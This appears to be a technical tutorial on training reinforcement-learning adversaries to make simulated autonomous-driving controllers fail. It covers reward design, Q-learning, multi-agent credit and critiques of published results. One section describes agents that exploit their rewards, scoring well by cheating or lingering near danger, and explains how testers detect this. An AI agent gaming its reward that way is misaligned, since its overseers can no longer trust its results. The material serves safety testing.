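A 20-step episode with three possible accelerations at each step has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences, and the lead car receives a single reward at the end of each one it tries. If it brakes at step 12 and the ego hits it at step 16, the reward doesn't show that the braking mattered and that the previous eleven choices perhaps did not. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and its simplest form updates the estimate for one state using the estimates for the next. The effect of the reward moves back one step per visit, so the car may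 have to pass through the same states some 20 times before its estimate for the first action changes.

A separate problem is that the final reward depends on the whole run, but the lead car's state contains only the distance and the two speeds. Two runs can reach the same state at step 15, one in which the lead car has broken no rules and one in which it was speeding at step 3. The first can still end in a lawful failure, but the second can get a reward of −1 at best. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so its estimate for that state blends the two outcomes.

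Adding a little memory to the state solves this. It needs one marker for each broken rule and the lowest margin so far, mₜ, which is the smallest value that the distance minus 4.7 m has taken up to step t. The tester can then reward each new low as it happens:

$$r_t = m_{t-1} - m_t$$

In a run whose margins are 4.3, 2.3, 0.5 and −0.2 m, the agent receives rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.7, a total of 4.5. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the first margin minus the lowest one. For a given starting position, and without discounting, this total ranks lawful runs exactly as a single reward at the end based on the unclamped robustness would. The agent also gets credit as soon as the distance shrinks.

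The penalty for breaking a rule has to grow with the step rewards. An agent that collects 4.5 in step rewards before an unlawful crash and then loses 1 still ends with 3.5. The tester can subtract the step rewards at the end of any unlawful run, or set the penalty higher than their maximum total.

Qin and colleagues call their method of converting formulas into rewards "simplistic" and leave refinements to later work. Much of the research on STL and reinforcement learning is about agents that should satisfy a formula. The ado agent also has a formula to satisfy, the negation of the ego's specification. Two recent examples of this research are *TGPO* (2025), on optimising policies for STL tasks, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and issues rewards based on it. This provides the kind of memory that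 is missing from the lead car's three numbers.

### Smoothed robustness

Akazaki and colleagues had a reward for every step in 2018, in *Falsification of Cyber Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method handles specifications of the form "always φ". The robustness of such a formula is a minimum over time, which can't be divided among the steps. They therefore replace it with a smooth approximation:

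$$\min_k \rho_k \;\approx\; -\log\Big(1 + \sum_k \big(e^{-\rho_k} - 1\big)\Big)$$

Here ρₖ is the robustness of φ at step k. Making the right-hand side small is the same as making the sum large, and a sum does divide into steps. Each step therefore earns

$$r_k = e^{-\rho_k} - 1$$

with no discounting. The reward is zero when the system is exactly on the threshold, positive when it is in violation and close to −1 when it is far from danger.

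Some formulas depend on future events, which makes them awkward to score step by step. For example, whether the ego reopens the gap "within three seconds" is unknown until the three seconds have passed. Akazaki and colleagues rewrite such formulas to use only past events, so that the reward at each moment reflects what happened three seconds earlier.

The approximation is loose. For the four margins above, the step rewards are −0.99, −0.90, −0.39 and 0.22, which add up to −2.06. This makes the expression inside the logarithm negative, so the logarithm is undefined. The step rewards are still usable, because in episodes of equal length the "−1" terms add the same constant to every run and don't affect which run scores higher.

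A more practical problem is that the sum includes every moment of near danger. A run in which the ego stays 0.3 m above its limit for all four steps earns about −0.26 per step, or −1.04 in total. It scores higher than the run above, in which the ego fails by 0.2 m. An ado agent trained this way could learn to keep the ego close to the limit instead of pushing it over, and longer episodes make this worse. Multiplying the robustness by a constant such as 10 before taking the exponential gives the violation much more weight, and in this example the run with the failure then scores higher.

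This affects Akazaki and colleagues less because their search stops at the first violation, so their agent has to cross the threshold only once, even by chance. A reusable ado agent has to cross it repeatedly, so any preference for near misses remains in its policy.

Their tests, on a model of an automatic transmission, suggest when a step reward helps. For the requirement that the vehicle never exceed a certain speed, one of their two learning algorithms found a violation in all 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations each. Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, two conventional optimisers, found none. For a requirement about staying in first gear after shifting into it, the same algorithm succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, while cross-entropy succeeded in 17. Akazaki and colleagues think the likely reason is that a gear is either engaged or not, so robustness barely indicates when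 a violation is near. They add that the algorithm tended to choose extreme inputs, which don't violate that requirement. The same could happen with a rule about a traffic light, which is also either red or not.

Their method has no ado rules. A longer treatment by Yamagata, Liu, Akazaki and colleagues appeared in 2021 under the same title.

Combining smoothed rewards with ado rules can encourage rule-breaking if breaking a rule ends the episode. A lead car that stays 4.3 m clear of the threshold loses about 0.99 per step, or nearly 20 over 20 steps. If speeding ends the episode at once with a penalty of 1, the car's total is about −2. Until it learns to threaten the ego, it therefore scores best by speeding immediately.

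### Rewards for progress and speed

Chang, Vargas and colleagues give their attacking car one fixed reward at the end if it has met its goal and another if it hasn't. Before that, each step earns

$$c_1\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + c_2\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}}$$

where x is the car's position and v its speed. (They label both quantities "ego" without defining it. The car that learns is the attacker, so they probably mean that one.)

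These step rewards are for driving forwards and fast, and have no direct connection with danger. They are presumably meant to keep the attacker moving, since a parked car would learn little about traffic. The forward term measures movement along one coordinate, which suits a straight road but could reward driving the wrong way on a bend or after a turn.

The final reward also discards the size of the margin. A run in which two victims come within a centimetre of violating the safe distance gets the same final reward as one in which they never get near each other. Qin and colleagues' reward would be higher for the near miss.

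The weights determine whether the attacker pursues its goal, but Chang, Vargas and colleagues don't give them. Suppose c₁ is zero, c₂ is 1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Driving at top speed for the whole episode earns a reward of 100. If the attacker has to travel at half speed for 60 steps to cause a crash, it loses 30, so the reward for success must be at least 30 higher than the reward for failure. Otherwise the attacker's best policy is to speed away from the traffic it should be testing. Adaptive stress testing adds a different kind of step reward, for behaviour that is likely in real traffic, and its weight must be chosen just as carefully.

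### Recognising an agent that exploits its reward

An agent exploits its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what the tester wanted. Its total reward rises during training just as a successful agent's does, so the tester can't detect the exploit from the reward curve.

The separate counts that Qin and colleagues kept of lawful and unlawful failures are much more useful. A tester who also logs each part of the reward can usually find the cause:

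| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rise, mostly in runs with broken rules | The penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating | Raise the penalty above everything else the agent can earn |
| Reward rises but lawful failures don't | Step rewards outweigh the goal | Lower the step rewards or raise the final one |
| The distance settles just above the threshold | The agent earns reward for each moment of near danger | Reward only new lows, or add a bonus for real failures |
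| Episodes get shorter and end with a broken rule | Ending the episode costs less than continuing | Let the episode run on, or raise the penalty |
| Nearly all lawful failures use the same strange manoeuvre | The formula permits something the tester meant to forbid | Tighten the ado rules and retrain |

Some of these patterns are normal early in training. Qin and colleagues show a series of episodes in which the lane-changing car first merges far ahead of the ego, then tries steeper and closer approaches, and at one point hits the ego by breaking traffic rules. A later episode shows a crash in which the lane-changing car obeys the rules. If the penalty had been too small, training could have settled on the crash that breaks them.

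The tester should judge success by checking the recorded traces against the original formulas, not by the reward. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in diffusion models, which generate whole traffic scenes from random noise. If the objective and the validity check are separate, a scene can score well on the first and fail the second. In one example, the specification required the attacking car to cut in and leave an unsafe gap, but not to cause a collision. Optimised against an ego that was already reacting, the attacker adapted to the ego's response, cut in and braked to a standstill. The monitor rejected the scene because an ego that hadn't reacted would have hit the attacker.

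Before training any agents, the tester can run an easier check on the reward function by scripting a few ado agents by hand. One causes a lawful failure, one narrowly misses, one drives along harmlessly, and several cheat by reversing, speeding, parking or ending the episode early. The reward function should score them in roughly that order, from highest to lowest. If a cheat scores higher than the lawful failure, a trained agent is likely to learn that cheat.

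## Training the agent with tabular and deep reinforcement learning

With the reward settled, training is a loop. For the lead car in the car-following scenario, one pass goes like this:

1. Pick a starting state at random, meaning a distance and two speeds. Qin and colleagues give every state some chance of coming up.
2. Run the simulator. At each step the lead car picks an acceleration, the ego's controller reacts, and the program records the state, the action and the state that followed.
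3. When the episode ends, compute the robustness of the specification and the ado rules on the trace and turn it into a reward.
4. Use the recorded steps and the reward to adjust the lead car's policy.
5. Start again, until the budget of episodes or hours runs out.

The lead car's early estimates are mostly wrong, so it has to keep trying actions that look bad. The usual method is an ε-greedy policy, in which the car picks a random acceleration with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. After training, Qin and colleagues remove the randomness, so the agent always takes its policy's top-ranked action.

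### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning keeps a table with one row per state and one column per action. The entry q(x, a) estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the program moves one entry a little towards a better estimate:

$$q(x,a) \leftarrow q(x,a) + \alpha\Big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} q(x',a') - q(x,a)\Big]$$

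Here x′ is the next state, R is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves.

Suppose the lead car is 8 m ahead, the ego is driving at 12 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s. The table's estimates are 0.10 for braking, 0.05 for holding speed and −0.20 for speeding up. The lead car brakes, and the best estimate in the state it reaches is 0.15. The episode isn't over, so R is zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the entry for braking becomes

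$$0.10 + 0.1\,(0 + 0.99 \times 0.15 - 0.10) \approx 0.105$$

A few steps later the distance falls to 4.5 m and the episode ends with a reward of 0.2. There is no next state, so an entry of 0.05 for the last action would become 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.065. The other entries don't change.

A table needs a finite number of rows, so the tester has to divide distance and speed into bins. With distances up to 50 m in bins of 1 m, and both speeds up to 30 m/s in bins of 1 m/s, there are 50 × 30 × 30 = 45,000 states and, with three accelerations, 135,000 entries. A run of 233 episodes with 20 steps each makes 4,660 updates, which can change at most 3.5% of the entries. Bins of 5 m and 5 m/s reduce the table to 1,080 entries, but then the lead car cannot distinguish 5 m from 9 m when deciding whether to brake.

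Finer bins or extra variables multiply the size of the table. Halving the width of every bin gives about 1.1 million entries. With the original bins, adding the memory that the final reward requires, say two markers for broken rules and 20 levels for the lowest margin so far, gives 10.8 million. Adding a second ado car, with its own distance, speed and three accelerations, increases the original table to about 608 million.

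### Replacing the table with a network

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action, so the tester no longer has to choose bins. A small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs has 4,611 adjustable weights. Adding the second car brings two more inputs and raises the number of outputs to nine, one per joint action, for a total of 5,129 weights.

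The update aims at the same target as before, but now gradient descent changes the weights w to reduce the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(R + \gamma \max_{a'} q(x',a',w) - q(x,a,w)\Big)^2$$

Changing the weights for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. If the lead car learns that braking works at 8 m, its estimate for braking at 8.3 m rises too, even if it has never been at that distance. The same effect can make accurate estimates worse.

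Consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical, and a network trained only on the latest ones tends to lose what it learned earlier. Deep Q-learning therefore stores past steps in a replay buffer. At each update, the program trains on the current step and a random batch from the buffer, so a single crash can contribute to many updates.

Qin and colleagues note that tabular reinforcement learning converges to the optimal values, while deep reinforcement learning may not. The tabular guarantee assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state and action, and that the state contains everything the future depends on. Neither assumption holds for a lead car that trains for only a few hundred episodes and whose state doesn't record which rules it has broken, so the tabular method's advantage is small in practice.

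### When the actions are continuous

Both methods have to compare the estimates for all possible actions. This is easy with three accelerations. If an ado car steers as well as accelerates, and each control has 11 levels, there are 121 actions. If the controls are continuous, the methods have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the best action.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) avoids the comparison by training a network that outputs the policy directly. For continuous control, the network typically outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve from which the car draws its acceleration. PPO then makes well-rewarded actions more likely, while keeping each new policy close to the previous one so that one unlucky batch of data can't ruin the policy. PPO also works with discrete actions, which Qin and colleagues used in the pursuit game.

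Soft actor-critic trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates values, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. It also reuses past data from a replay buffer, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Reusing data can save a lot of time when an episode takes half a minute to simulate.

### Table against network on car following

In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained the lead car with both a table and a deep Q-network:

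| | Episodes | Successes | Success rate per episode | Time | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 233 | 130 | 55.8% | 17,421 s | 75 s |
| Network | 233 | 128 | 54.9% | 6,965 s | 30 s |

A difference of two successes is well within chance, so the two methods did equally well, but the network took only 40% of the time. Qin and colleagues attribute the table's extra time to storing and reloading it between simulations. That delay comes more from their program than from Q-learning. A table of 135,000 numbers is about a megabyte and should load in a fraction of a second, so 45 extra seconds per episode suggest a far larger table or a slow way of saving it. The average time per episode rose to 83 s when they ran the table for 488 episodes, as expected if the file was growing, while the network's average stayed at 29 s over 853 episodes.

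Each row is a single training run. The final version gives the same times in hours and labels them "average runtime", which makes them look like averages over several runs.

The success rates also count every episode since the start of training, including the early ones in which the lead car was acting almost at random. They say little about how good the finished agent was. Another series from 2019, for the lane-change scenario, shows the effect. The success rate per episode crept up from 60% after 162 episodes to 64% after 252. But the last 90 episodes contained 65 successes, or 72%. (The final version reports nearly the same series for the yellow-light scenario, so its origin is uncertain.)

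A more serious gap is that the final version isn't compared with a random lead car. On the grid, random pursuers caught the ego from about 10% of starting positions and the trained pursuer from 68%, so training clearly helped there. In car following, where the failure threshold leaves 16 cm between the bumpers, a lead car that brakes and accelerates at random might also cause quite a few failures.

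### The claim that training finds every failure

The 2019 version claims that the method can find every failure trace that a conventional falsification tool can. The final version makes a weaker form of this claim, that deep Q-learning "will eventually find a counterexample trace if it exists".

Suppose the agent explores with an ε-soft policy, which gives every action a probability of at least ε in every state. If some sequence of T actions leads to a failure from a given start, the agent takes that sequence with probability at least ε^T each time it starts there. Because ε^T is above zero, the failure will occur with probability 1 over an unlimited number of such episodes.

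The proof is correct but has no practical use. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ per episode. At 30 seconds an episode, the expected wait would be around 10²⁰ years. A lead car that chose its accelerations at random would do much better, with one chance in 3.5 billion of producing any given sequence. An ε-greedy car does even worse than the bound, because it splits ε among the three accelerations, leaving the less favoured ones with a probability of only about 0.017 each.

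Training is easier than this in practice, because many sequences usually lead to a failure and the learned policy already chooses most of the right actions. If the policy's most likely action is right in 17 of the 20 steps, and it takes that action 90% of the time, the chance of completing the sequence is 0.9¹⁷ × 0.05³, or about one in 48,000, which corresponds to 17 days of simulation. But this estimate assumes that learning has gone well, which the proof doesn't establish.

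The claim also has limits that more time wouldn't remove. The agent can't find a failure that needs an acceleration between the three available ones. Many programs reduce ε towards zero during training, which can break the assumption, and PPO sets no minimum probability for an action. An agent that finds a failure by chance may also not learn to repeat it, so finding a trace is a weaker result than learning a reusable policy, which is the method's aim.

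### One controller for several agents

Qin and colleagues propose a joint controller for several ado agents. It can coordinate them, for instance by keeping one car beside the ego while another brakes in front. But a deep Q-network needs an output for every joint action, so five cars with three choices each require 243 outputs.

Giving each car its own policy avoids this, since five networks need only 15 outputs in total. But it creates two other problems, which Rahmani and colleagues list among the main challenges of multi-agent learning in driving simulation. Each agent's learning changes the environment for the others, so experience in a replay buffer goes out of date. And when the ego fails, it isn't obvious which agent should get the reward.

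Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, object to joint controllers for a different reason. They argue that real road users decide independently, so a single program that moves everyone may produce unrealistic or even invalid behaviour. This concern is reasonable, but their experiments can't confirm it because they trained only one adversarial car and left cooperation among several to future work.

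Doreste and colleagues' study is more useful as an example of careful measurement. The ego, also a deep Q-network, drives behind the adversary on a two-lane highway in the HighwayEnv simulator. Once per second, the adversary can change lanes left or right, accelerate, decelerate or do nothing. It begins training with a copy of the ego's network, so it can already drive. The researchers trained the adversary ten times for 2,000 episodes each, then tested each trained version in ten further runs of 2,000 episodes with different random starts.

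The trained adversaries caused collisions in an average of 95% of test episodes (range 90% to 100%). An adversary choosing among the five actions at random caused collisions in 39%, so training does not account for all of the 95%. The random figure is surprisingly high, given that the same ego had failed in about 1% of episodes or fewer behind an ordinary rule-based car. One likely reason is that the cars start only 0.5 to 2 m apart at 20 to 30 m/s.

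With one adversary, credit has to be assigned only among its own steps. The adversary earns a reward at every step for driving well and for closing in on the ego, and a collision adds a tenth of what it has earned so far. It can earn more by not crashing. A car that stays ahead at top speed in the right-hand lane earns about 1 per step, or 30 over a full episode, while a crash after three steps, the typical length, can't earn more than 6.6. The trained cars still crashed, which a low discount factor could explain, since it makes later rewards count for little. Doreste and colleagues consider the smooth reward essential, but they didn't test the same agent with a reward for collisions alone.

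They then trained the ego further against the best adversary, and the ego's failure rate fell to zero in all ten repetitions. The ego had learned to slow to the minimum speed. The adversary could no longer learn during this training, so a new one might still have found a way to cause collisions.

### Dividing the credit among several agents

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) uses a method between joint and independent control. Each ado agent has its own policy, but during training the critic, the network that estimates values, receives the observations and actions of every agent and of the ego. The agents can therefore act separately in the test, and a change in one agent's behaviour doesn't make the critic's estimates unreliable.

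Each agent gets a personal reward for driving quickly along its route and a share of an adversarial reward when the ego fails. To divide the adversarial reward, Wachi identifies which agents contributed by re-running the failed episode with the ego and one ado agent at a time. Any agent that alone makes the ego fail is a first-class contributor. Wachi then tries the remaining agents in pairs, and so on up to a chosen group size. With ten agents and no first-class contributors, testing single agents and pairs takes 10 + 45 = 55 extra simulations, and groups of three add 120 more.

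The second stage spreads the reward over time according to how close the agent was to the ego, using the weight

$$g_t = e^{-\beta d_t}$$

where d is the distance at step t and β sets how quickly the weight falls off. Take β = 0.1 per metre and a car that was 20, 10 and 5 m away in three successive steps. The weights are 0.14, 0.37 and 0.61, so the steps receive 12%, 33% and 55% of a total reward of 1. Contributors that stayed farther away get less.

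An agent's distance from the ego vehicle is only a rough guide to whether it caused a failure, because a car that forces the ego vehicle to swerve may be well clear by the time the ego vehicle hits something else. Re-running the scenario without that agent to see whether the failure still happens is a better test, although removing it may also change how the remaining agents behave.

Wachi's third measure deals with rare failures. If the ego fails in one episode out of 500, only about one in 16 random batches of 32 steps from the replay buffer contains a step from a failed episode. Wachi keeps failures and successes in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of each batch from each buffer.

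He tested the method in AirSim, a 3D driving simulator, against a rule-based ego on a two-lane, one-way road. A failure was an accident or a very late arrival, and each rate covers 1,000 episodes:

| How the ado agents learned | Ego fails, one ado agent | Ego fails, two ado agents | Ado agent itself fails (one agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
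| Both rewards | 5.4% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Both, with split buffer | 8.1% | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| Both, with reward spread by distance | 42.3% | 56.7% | 1.8% |
| The same, with contributor re-runs | 65.6% | 69.2% | 2.0% |
| All measures together | 78.1% | 84.5% | 2.8% |

Agents trained with only the adversarial reward drove into the ego car. Adding the personal reward stopped this, but the ego car then almost never failed until the agents received credit at the right time steps. Spreading the reward over time made the largest single difference, even with one ado agent.

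The re-runs apparently raised the failure rate from 42% to 66% even with a single ado agent. This is hard to explain, because re-running the episode with that agent alone just repeats it and gives no new information about who contributed. Wachi gives one figure per method, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gain. If so, the other gaps in the table are also less certain.

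Later work keeps both ideas. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies contributors among several adversaries and balances the training data with episodes in which the ego failed. In *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025), cars near the ego receive more of the shared reward, while distant cars mostly pursue their own driving goals.

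### Signs that training has failed

When an agent finds no failures, a scripted ado agent can help show why. If a hand-written manoeuvre causes a lawful failure, the task is possible and the training is at fault. The tester can then start episodes a few steps before the scripted crash and move the start back as the agent improves. With deep Q-learning or soft actor-critic, the tester can also add the scripted episode directly to the replay buffer. PPO can't use the episode this way because it learns from its current behaviour.

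If the trained agent causes failures, the tester should check how often a random agent causes them from the same starting states. If the trained agent does no better, it has learned nothing useful, even if its success rate is high.

An easy way to detect divergence is to look at the network's value estimates. When the only reward comes at the end and can't exceed 1, no state can be worth more than 1, so a network that outputs 3 is diverging. Lowering the learning rate often helps, as does computing the targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly.

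The success rate may also rise and then collapse. Doreste and colleagues guard against this by saving the network with the best average reward over 50 episodes instead of the last one. The tester should then measure the success rate with exploration turned off. If it drops sharply, random actions were causing many of the failures, and the policy needs more training before anyone reuses it.

An agent that succeeds from only a few starting states has probably trained on too narrow a range of them, and sampling the other states more often may help. If the agent always causes the same crash, training several agents from different random seeds may reveal other crashes. Repeating the training also helps show whether a good or bad result was luck, which a single run can't do. At the network's training speed in the car-following test, ten runs of 233 episodes would take about 19 hours on one machine.

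With several ado agents, the tester should also log each agent's reward separately. If one agent causes all the failures, the others may be getting too little credit to learn from. They may also be unnecessary, in which case removing them makes the next round of training faster.

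## Other vehicles as adversarial agents

The three controllers that Qin and colleagues tested in CARLA are simple enough to write in a line or two, so one can work out on paper why the trained cars made them fail. Later researchers trained adversaries against neural-network driving policies, and the adversaries' success rates range from zero to over 90%.

### Car following

The ego's cruise control is a proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to how far the distance is from its target and how fast that distance is changing. At each step it computes

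$$u = K_p\,(d - d_{\text{safe}}) + K_d\,(v_{\text{ado}} - v_{\text{ego}})$$

and uses u as the throttle setting, cut off at a fixed upper and lower limit. The lead car observes the distance and both speeds, which are also the only measurements in the formula. The ego therefore always responds to a given state in the same way, and the lead car can learn that response.

Qin and colleagues show three episodes from the same starting position. In an early episode, the distance never falls below the collision threshold. In two later episodes, the lead car causes a collision using a different manoeuvre each time. The paper doesn't describe the manoeuvres in words, but the formula suggests how one could work.

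The two terms can cancel. Suppose the gains are K_p = 0.5 and K_d = 1, the target distance is the 4.7 m given in the final version, and the ego is driving at 15.5 m/s, 12 m behind a lead car at 12 m/s. The distance term is 0.5 × (12 − 4.7) = 3.65 and the speed term is −3.5, so u is 0.15. The throttle is still slightly open while the ego closes on the lead car at 3.5 m/s.

If the lead car now brakes at 6 m/s² almost to a standstill, it travels another 12 m. The bumpers were about 7.5 m apart, so the ego has 19.5 m to stop, but it needs 20 m at the same braking rate. It would hit the lead car even if it braked fully at once, which the controller doesn't do because u falls only gradually as the closing speed grows. The lead car can cause this collision by pulling away, letting the ego speed up to close the gap, and then braking.

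A better controller would keep a larger distance at higher speeds. At 15.5 m/s, a two-second gap is 31 m, but this controller's target is 4.7 m at any speed. As noted earlier, the 4.7 m may be a notation error, and a larger target would make the trick harder. It's also unclear how hard the ego can brake. Qin and colleagues describe the output as a throttle setting, and if its lower limit is zero, the ego can slow down only by coasting.

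### The lane change

On a two-lane highway, the ado car starts in the left lane and tries to merge to the right so that the ego hits it. The ego cruises until it predicts that the ado car will come too close sideways, then brakes hard. The prediction is

$$d_{\text{lka}} = d_{\text{lat}} - v_{\text{ado,lat}}\; t_{\text{lka}}$$

where d_lat is the present sideways distance, v_ado,lat is the ado car's sideways speed towards the ego, and t_lka is a fixed look-ahead time. The ego brakes when d_lka is at or below d_safe. The experiments presumably used a threshold below 4.7 m, since the ego would otherwise brake for any car in the next lane.

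With a threshold of 2 m and a look-ahead of half a second, an ado car drifting over at 1 m/s triggers the brakes when it is 2.5 m away sideways. By then it has covered almost a third of the distance between the lanes.

A worse problem is that the formula omits distance and speed along the road, so the ado car can brake in its own lane without any reaction from the ego. In one starting state from which Qin and colleagues found a failure, both cars travel at 12 m/s and are 16 m apart in a straight line, with about 11 m between the bumpers lengthwise. If the ado car brakes at 6 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, it slows to 3 m/s and the gap shrinks to 4.3 m. If it also drifts sideways so that the ego starts braking only at that moment, the ego is closing at 9 m/s and needs to brake at about 9.4 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is close to the limit of an ordinary car on dry asphalt. The ado car stays in front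 throughout, as its rule requires.

The published episodes suggest that the agent also used the sideways prediction. After the early merges far ahead of the ego, the ado car first shifts left, away from the ego, and then turns in. In a later episode it shifts left substantially and cuts across at a steep angle. Moving left makes the predicted gap larger, so the ego keeps cruising. The leftward shift may also be left over from random exploration, since none of the episodes that show it includes a crash.

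### The yellow light

Here the ado car leads the ego towards a traffic light. It starts 30 m before the stopping point, and the light is yellow and turns red after two seconds. Qin and colleagues list the two speeds and the distance between the cars as part of what the agent observes. They mention neither the light nor the distance to it, although one of the agent's rules is about running red lights. The agent can manage without them because the car's starting position and the light's timing are the same in every episode.

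The ego uses cruise control until a formula tells it to brake. With r for the time left until red, and the acceleration a negative for braking, the formula is

$$d = v_{\text{ego}}\, r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a\, r^2$$

The ego keeps cruising as long as d + δ is less than its distance from the stopping point. Here d is the distance the ego covers while braking until the light turns red, whether or not it has stopped by then, and δ could be the width of the junction. Qin and colleagues inaccurately describe d as the distance the ego needs to stop before the light turns red.

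At 20 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and two seconds left, the ego covers 40 − 12 = 28 m and is still moving at 8 m/s. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. The error grows as time runs out:

| Time left until red | Distance from the formula | Speed when the light turns red | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 28 m | 8 m/s | 33.3 m |
| 1 s | 17 m | 14 m/s | 33.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 9.3 m | 17 m/s | 33.3 m |
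| 0 s | 0 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m |

Suppose the ego is alone on the road, driving at 20 m/s, and is 60 m from the stopping point when the light turns yellow. The formula never makes it brake. Two seconds later the light is red, and the ego is 20 m from the stopping point, still driving at 20 m/s and too close to stop in time. If δ is 5 m and the ego brakes fully as soon as the light is red, it runs the light from any starting distance between 23 and 73 m.

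A correct controller would have a safe choice at every distance, because it can stop from 33.3 m or more, and from 35 m or less it can hold its speed and clear the 5 m junction before red. The controller should compare its distance with the stopping distance, v²/(2|a|), and drive on only if it can't stop.

In the run that Qin and colleagues describe, the ado car clears the junction on yellow while the ego follows at an appropriate distance, brakes too late and is inside the junction when the light turns red. The ado car needs very little skill to expose this fault, because driving through at a steady speed is enough. With δ at 5 m, it must average 17.5 m/s to clear the junction lawfully. An ego that follows 15 m behind at that speed is 10 m short of the stopping point when the light turns red, and needs 25.5 m to stop.

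### Success rates that moved between scenarios

Qin and colleagues report success rates as the share of training episodes in which the ego failed. An early version of their work assigned several of these rates to different scenarios than the later versions do:

| Episodes | Success rate | Run time | Scenario in the early version | Scenario in later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 71.69% (later 71%) | 9,116 s, or 2.53 h | Car following, 5.5 m threshold | Lane change |
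| 371 | about 76% | 9.44 h in the later versions | Car following, 5.5 m threshold | Lane change |
| 162 | 59.88% (later about 60%) | 6,797 s, or about 1.89 h | Lane change | Yellow light |

The episode counts, rates and run times are identical, so these are almost certainly the same runs under new labels. The early labels may have been wrong and corrected later, or the revision may have introduced the mistake. The papers don't explain the change.

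The rate for each scenario is therefore uncertain. If the later labels are right, the lane-changing car succeeded in about 76% of episodes. If the early ones are right, it succeeded in 60% to 64%, and there is no published rate for the yellow light. What counts as a success also changes. With a threshold of 5.5 m in car following, the ego fails if it comes within 96 cm of the lead car's bumper, even without touching it, whereas the later versions describe the 71% as collisions. Only the rate of about 55% for car following at 4.7 m, which both the table and the network reached, is assigned to the same scenario in the early and later versions.

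### What simple controllers can show

All three egos have faults that an engineer could find with simple arithmetic. For example, setting the time left to zero in the yellow-light formula shows that something is wrong. In the experiments, reinforcement learning found such faults without access to the formulas, which is useful when the code is long or belongs to a supplier. The experiments don't show whether it can find faults that are hard to find in other ways.

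High success rates depend as much on the ego vehicle's controller as on the adversary's training. If a controller fails behind almost any lead car that brakes hard, even a mediocre adversary will succeed often. Without a random baseline in CARLA, the driving results alone can't show whether the high rates come from weak controllers or effective training. The ego vehicles also receive exact positions and speeds, so the tests don't cover errors from cameras and other sensors.

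### Learned car-following policies

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, ran a similar car-following test on two neural networks, one trained to imitate examples of driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Both try to stay two seconds behind the lead car. In earlier tests, each had driven for ten simulated hours behind a lead car performing hand-designed manoeuvres, including emergency ones, without colliding.

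The adversary drives the lead car on a straight highway in the CarMaker simulator. Every 40 milliseconds it observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the time gap between them, then chooses an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². Each episode ends after five minutes or when there is a collision. The road's friction varies between episodes, and none of the agents can observe it. The reward at each step is one divided by the time gap, capped at 100, so the adversary earns more reward by getting the follower closer.

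Kuutti and colleagues used four speed ranges for the lead car and trained five adversaries per range against each follower, for 2,500 episodes each. The table gives averages per training run:

| Lead car's speed | Collisions, imitation follower | Episodes before its first collision | Collisions, reinforcement-learned follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 (19%) | 563 | 0 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 (26%) | 579 | 2.0 |
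| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 (32%) | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 (13%) | 1,031 | 1.2 |

Across 50,000 episodes per follower, the imitation network collided 11,227 times and the other network 16 times. Both had trained behind lead cars driving at 17 to 30 m/s. The first row covers only speeds within that range, yet the imitation network still failed in nearly a fifth of those episodes.

The imitation network has a fault similar to the one in the proportional-derivative controller. When the time gap exceeds two seconds, the network keeps accelerating to close the gap, even if the lead car is already braking and the difference in speed is large. One adversary exploited this by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braking as hard as it could. Another slowed both cars down, accelerated to top speed, waited for the follower to chase it and then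 braked.

The manual tests had wrongly suggested that the imitation network was safer than the reinforcement-learned one. In those tests, the imitation network never came closer than 23.8 m to the lead car, while the reinforcement-learned one came within 7.8 m. But the adversaries could crash the imitation network thousands of times.

Kuutti and colleagues use an uneven comparison with the manual tests as proof of how effective their method is. The adversaries had over 8,000 simulated hours, while each manual test had ten. Even in the easiest speed range, the first collision took an average of 245 five-minute episodes, or about 20 hours, so ten hours with an adversary that started untrained would usually have found no collisions either. A fair baseline would be thousands of hours of random driving within the same limits.

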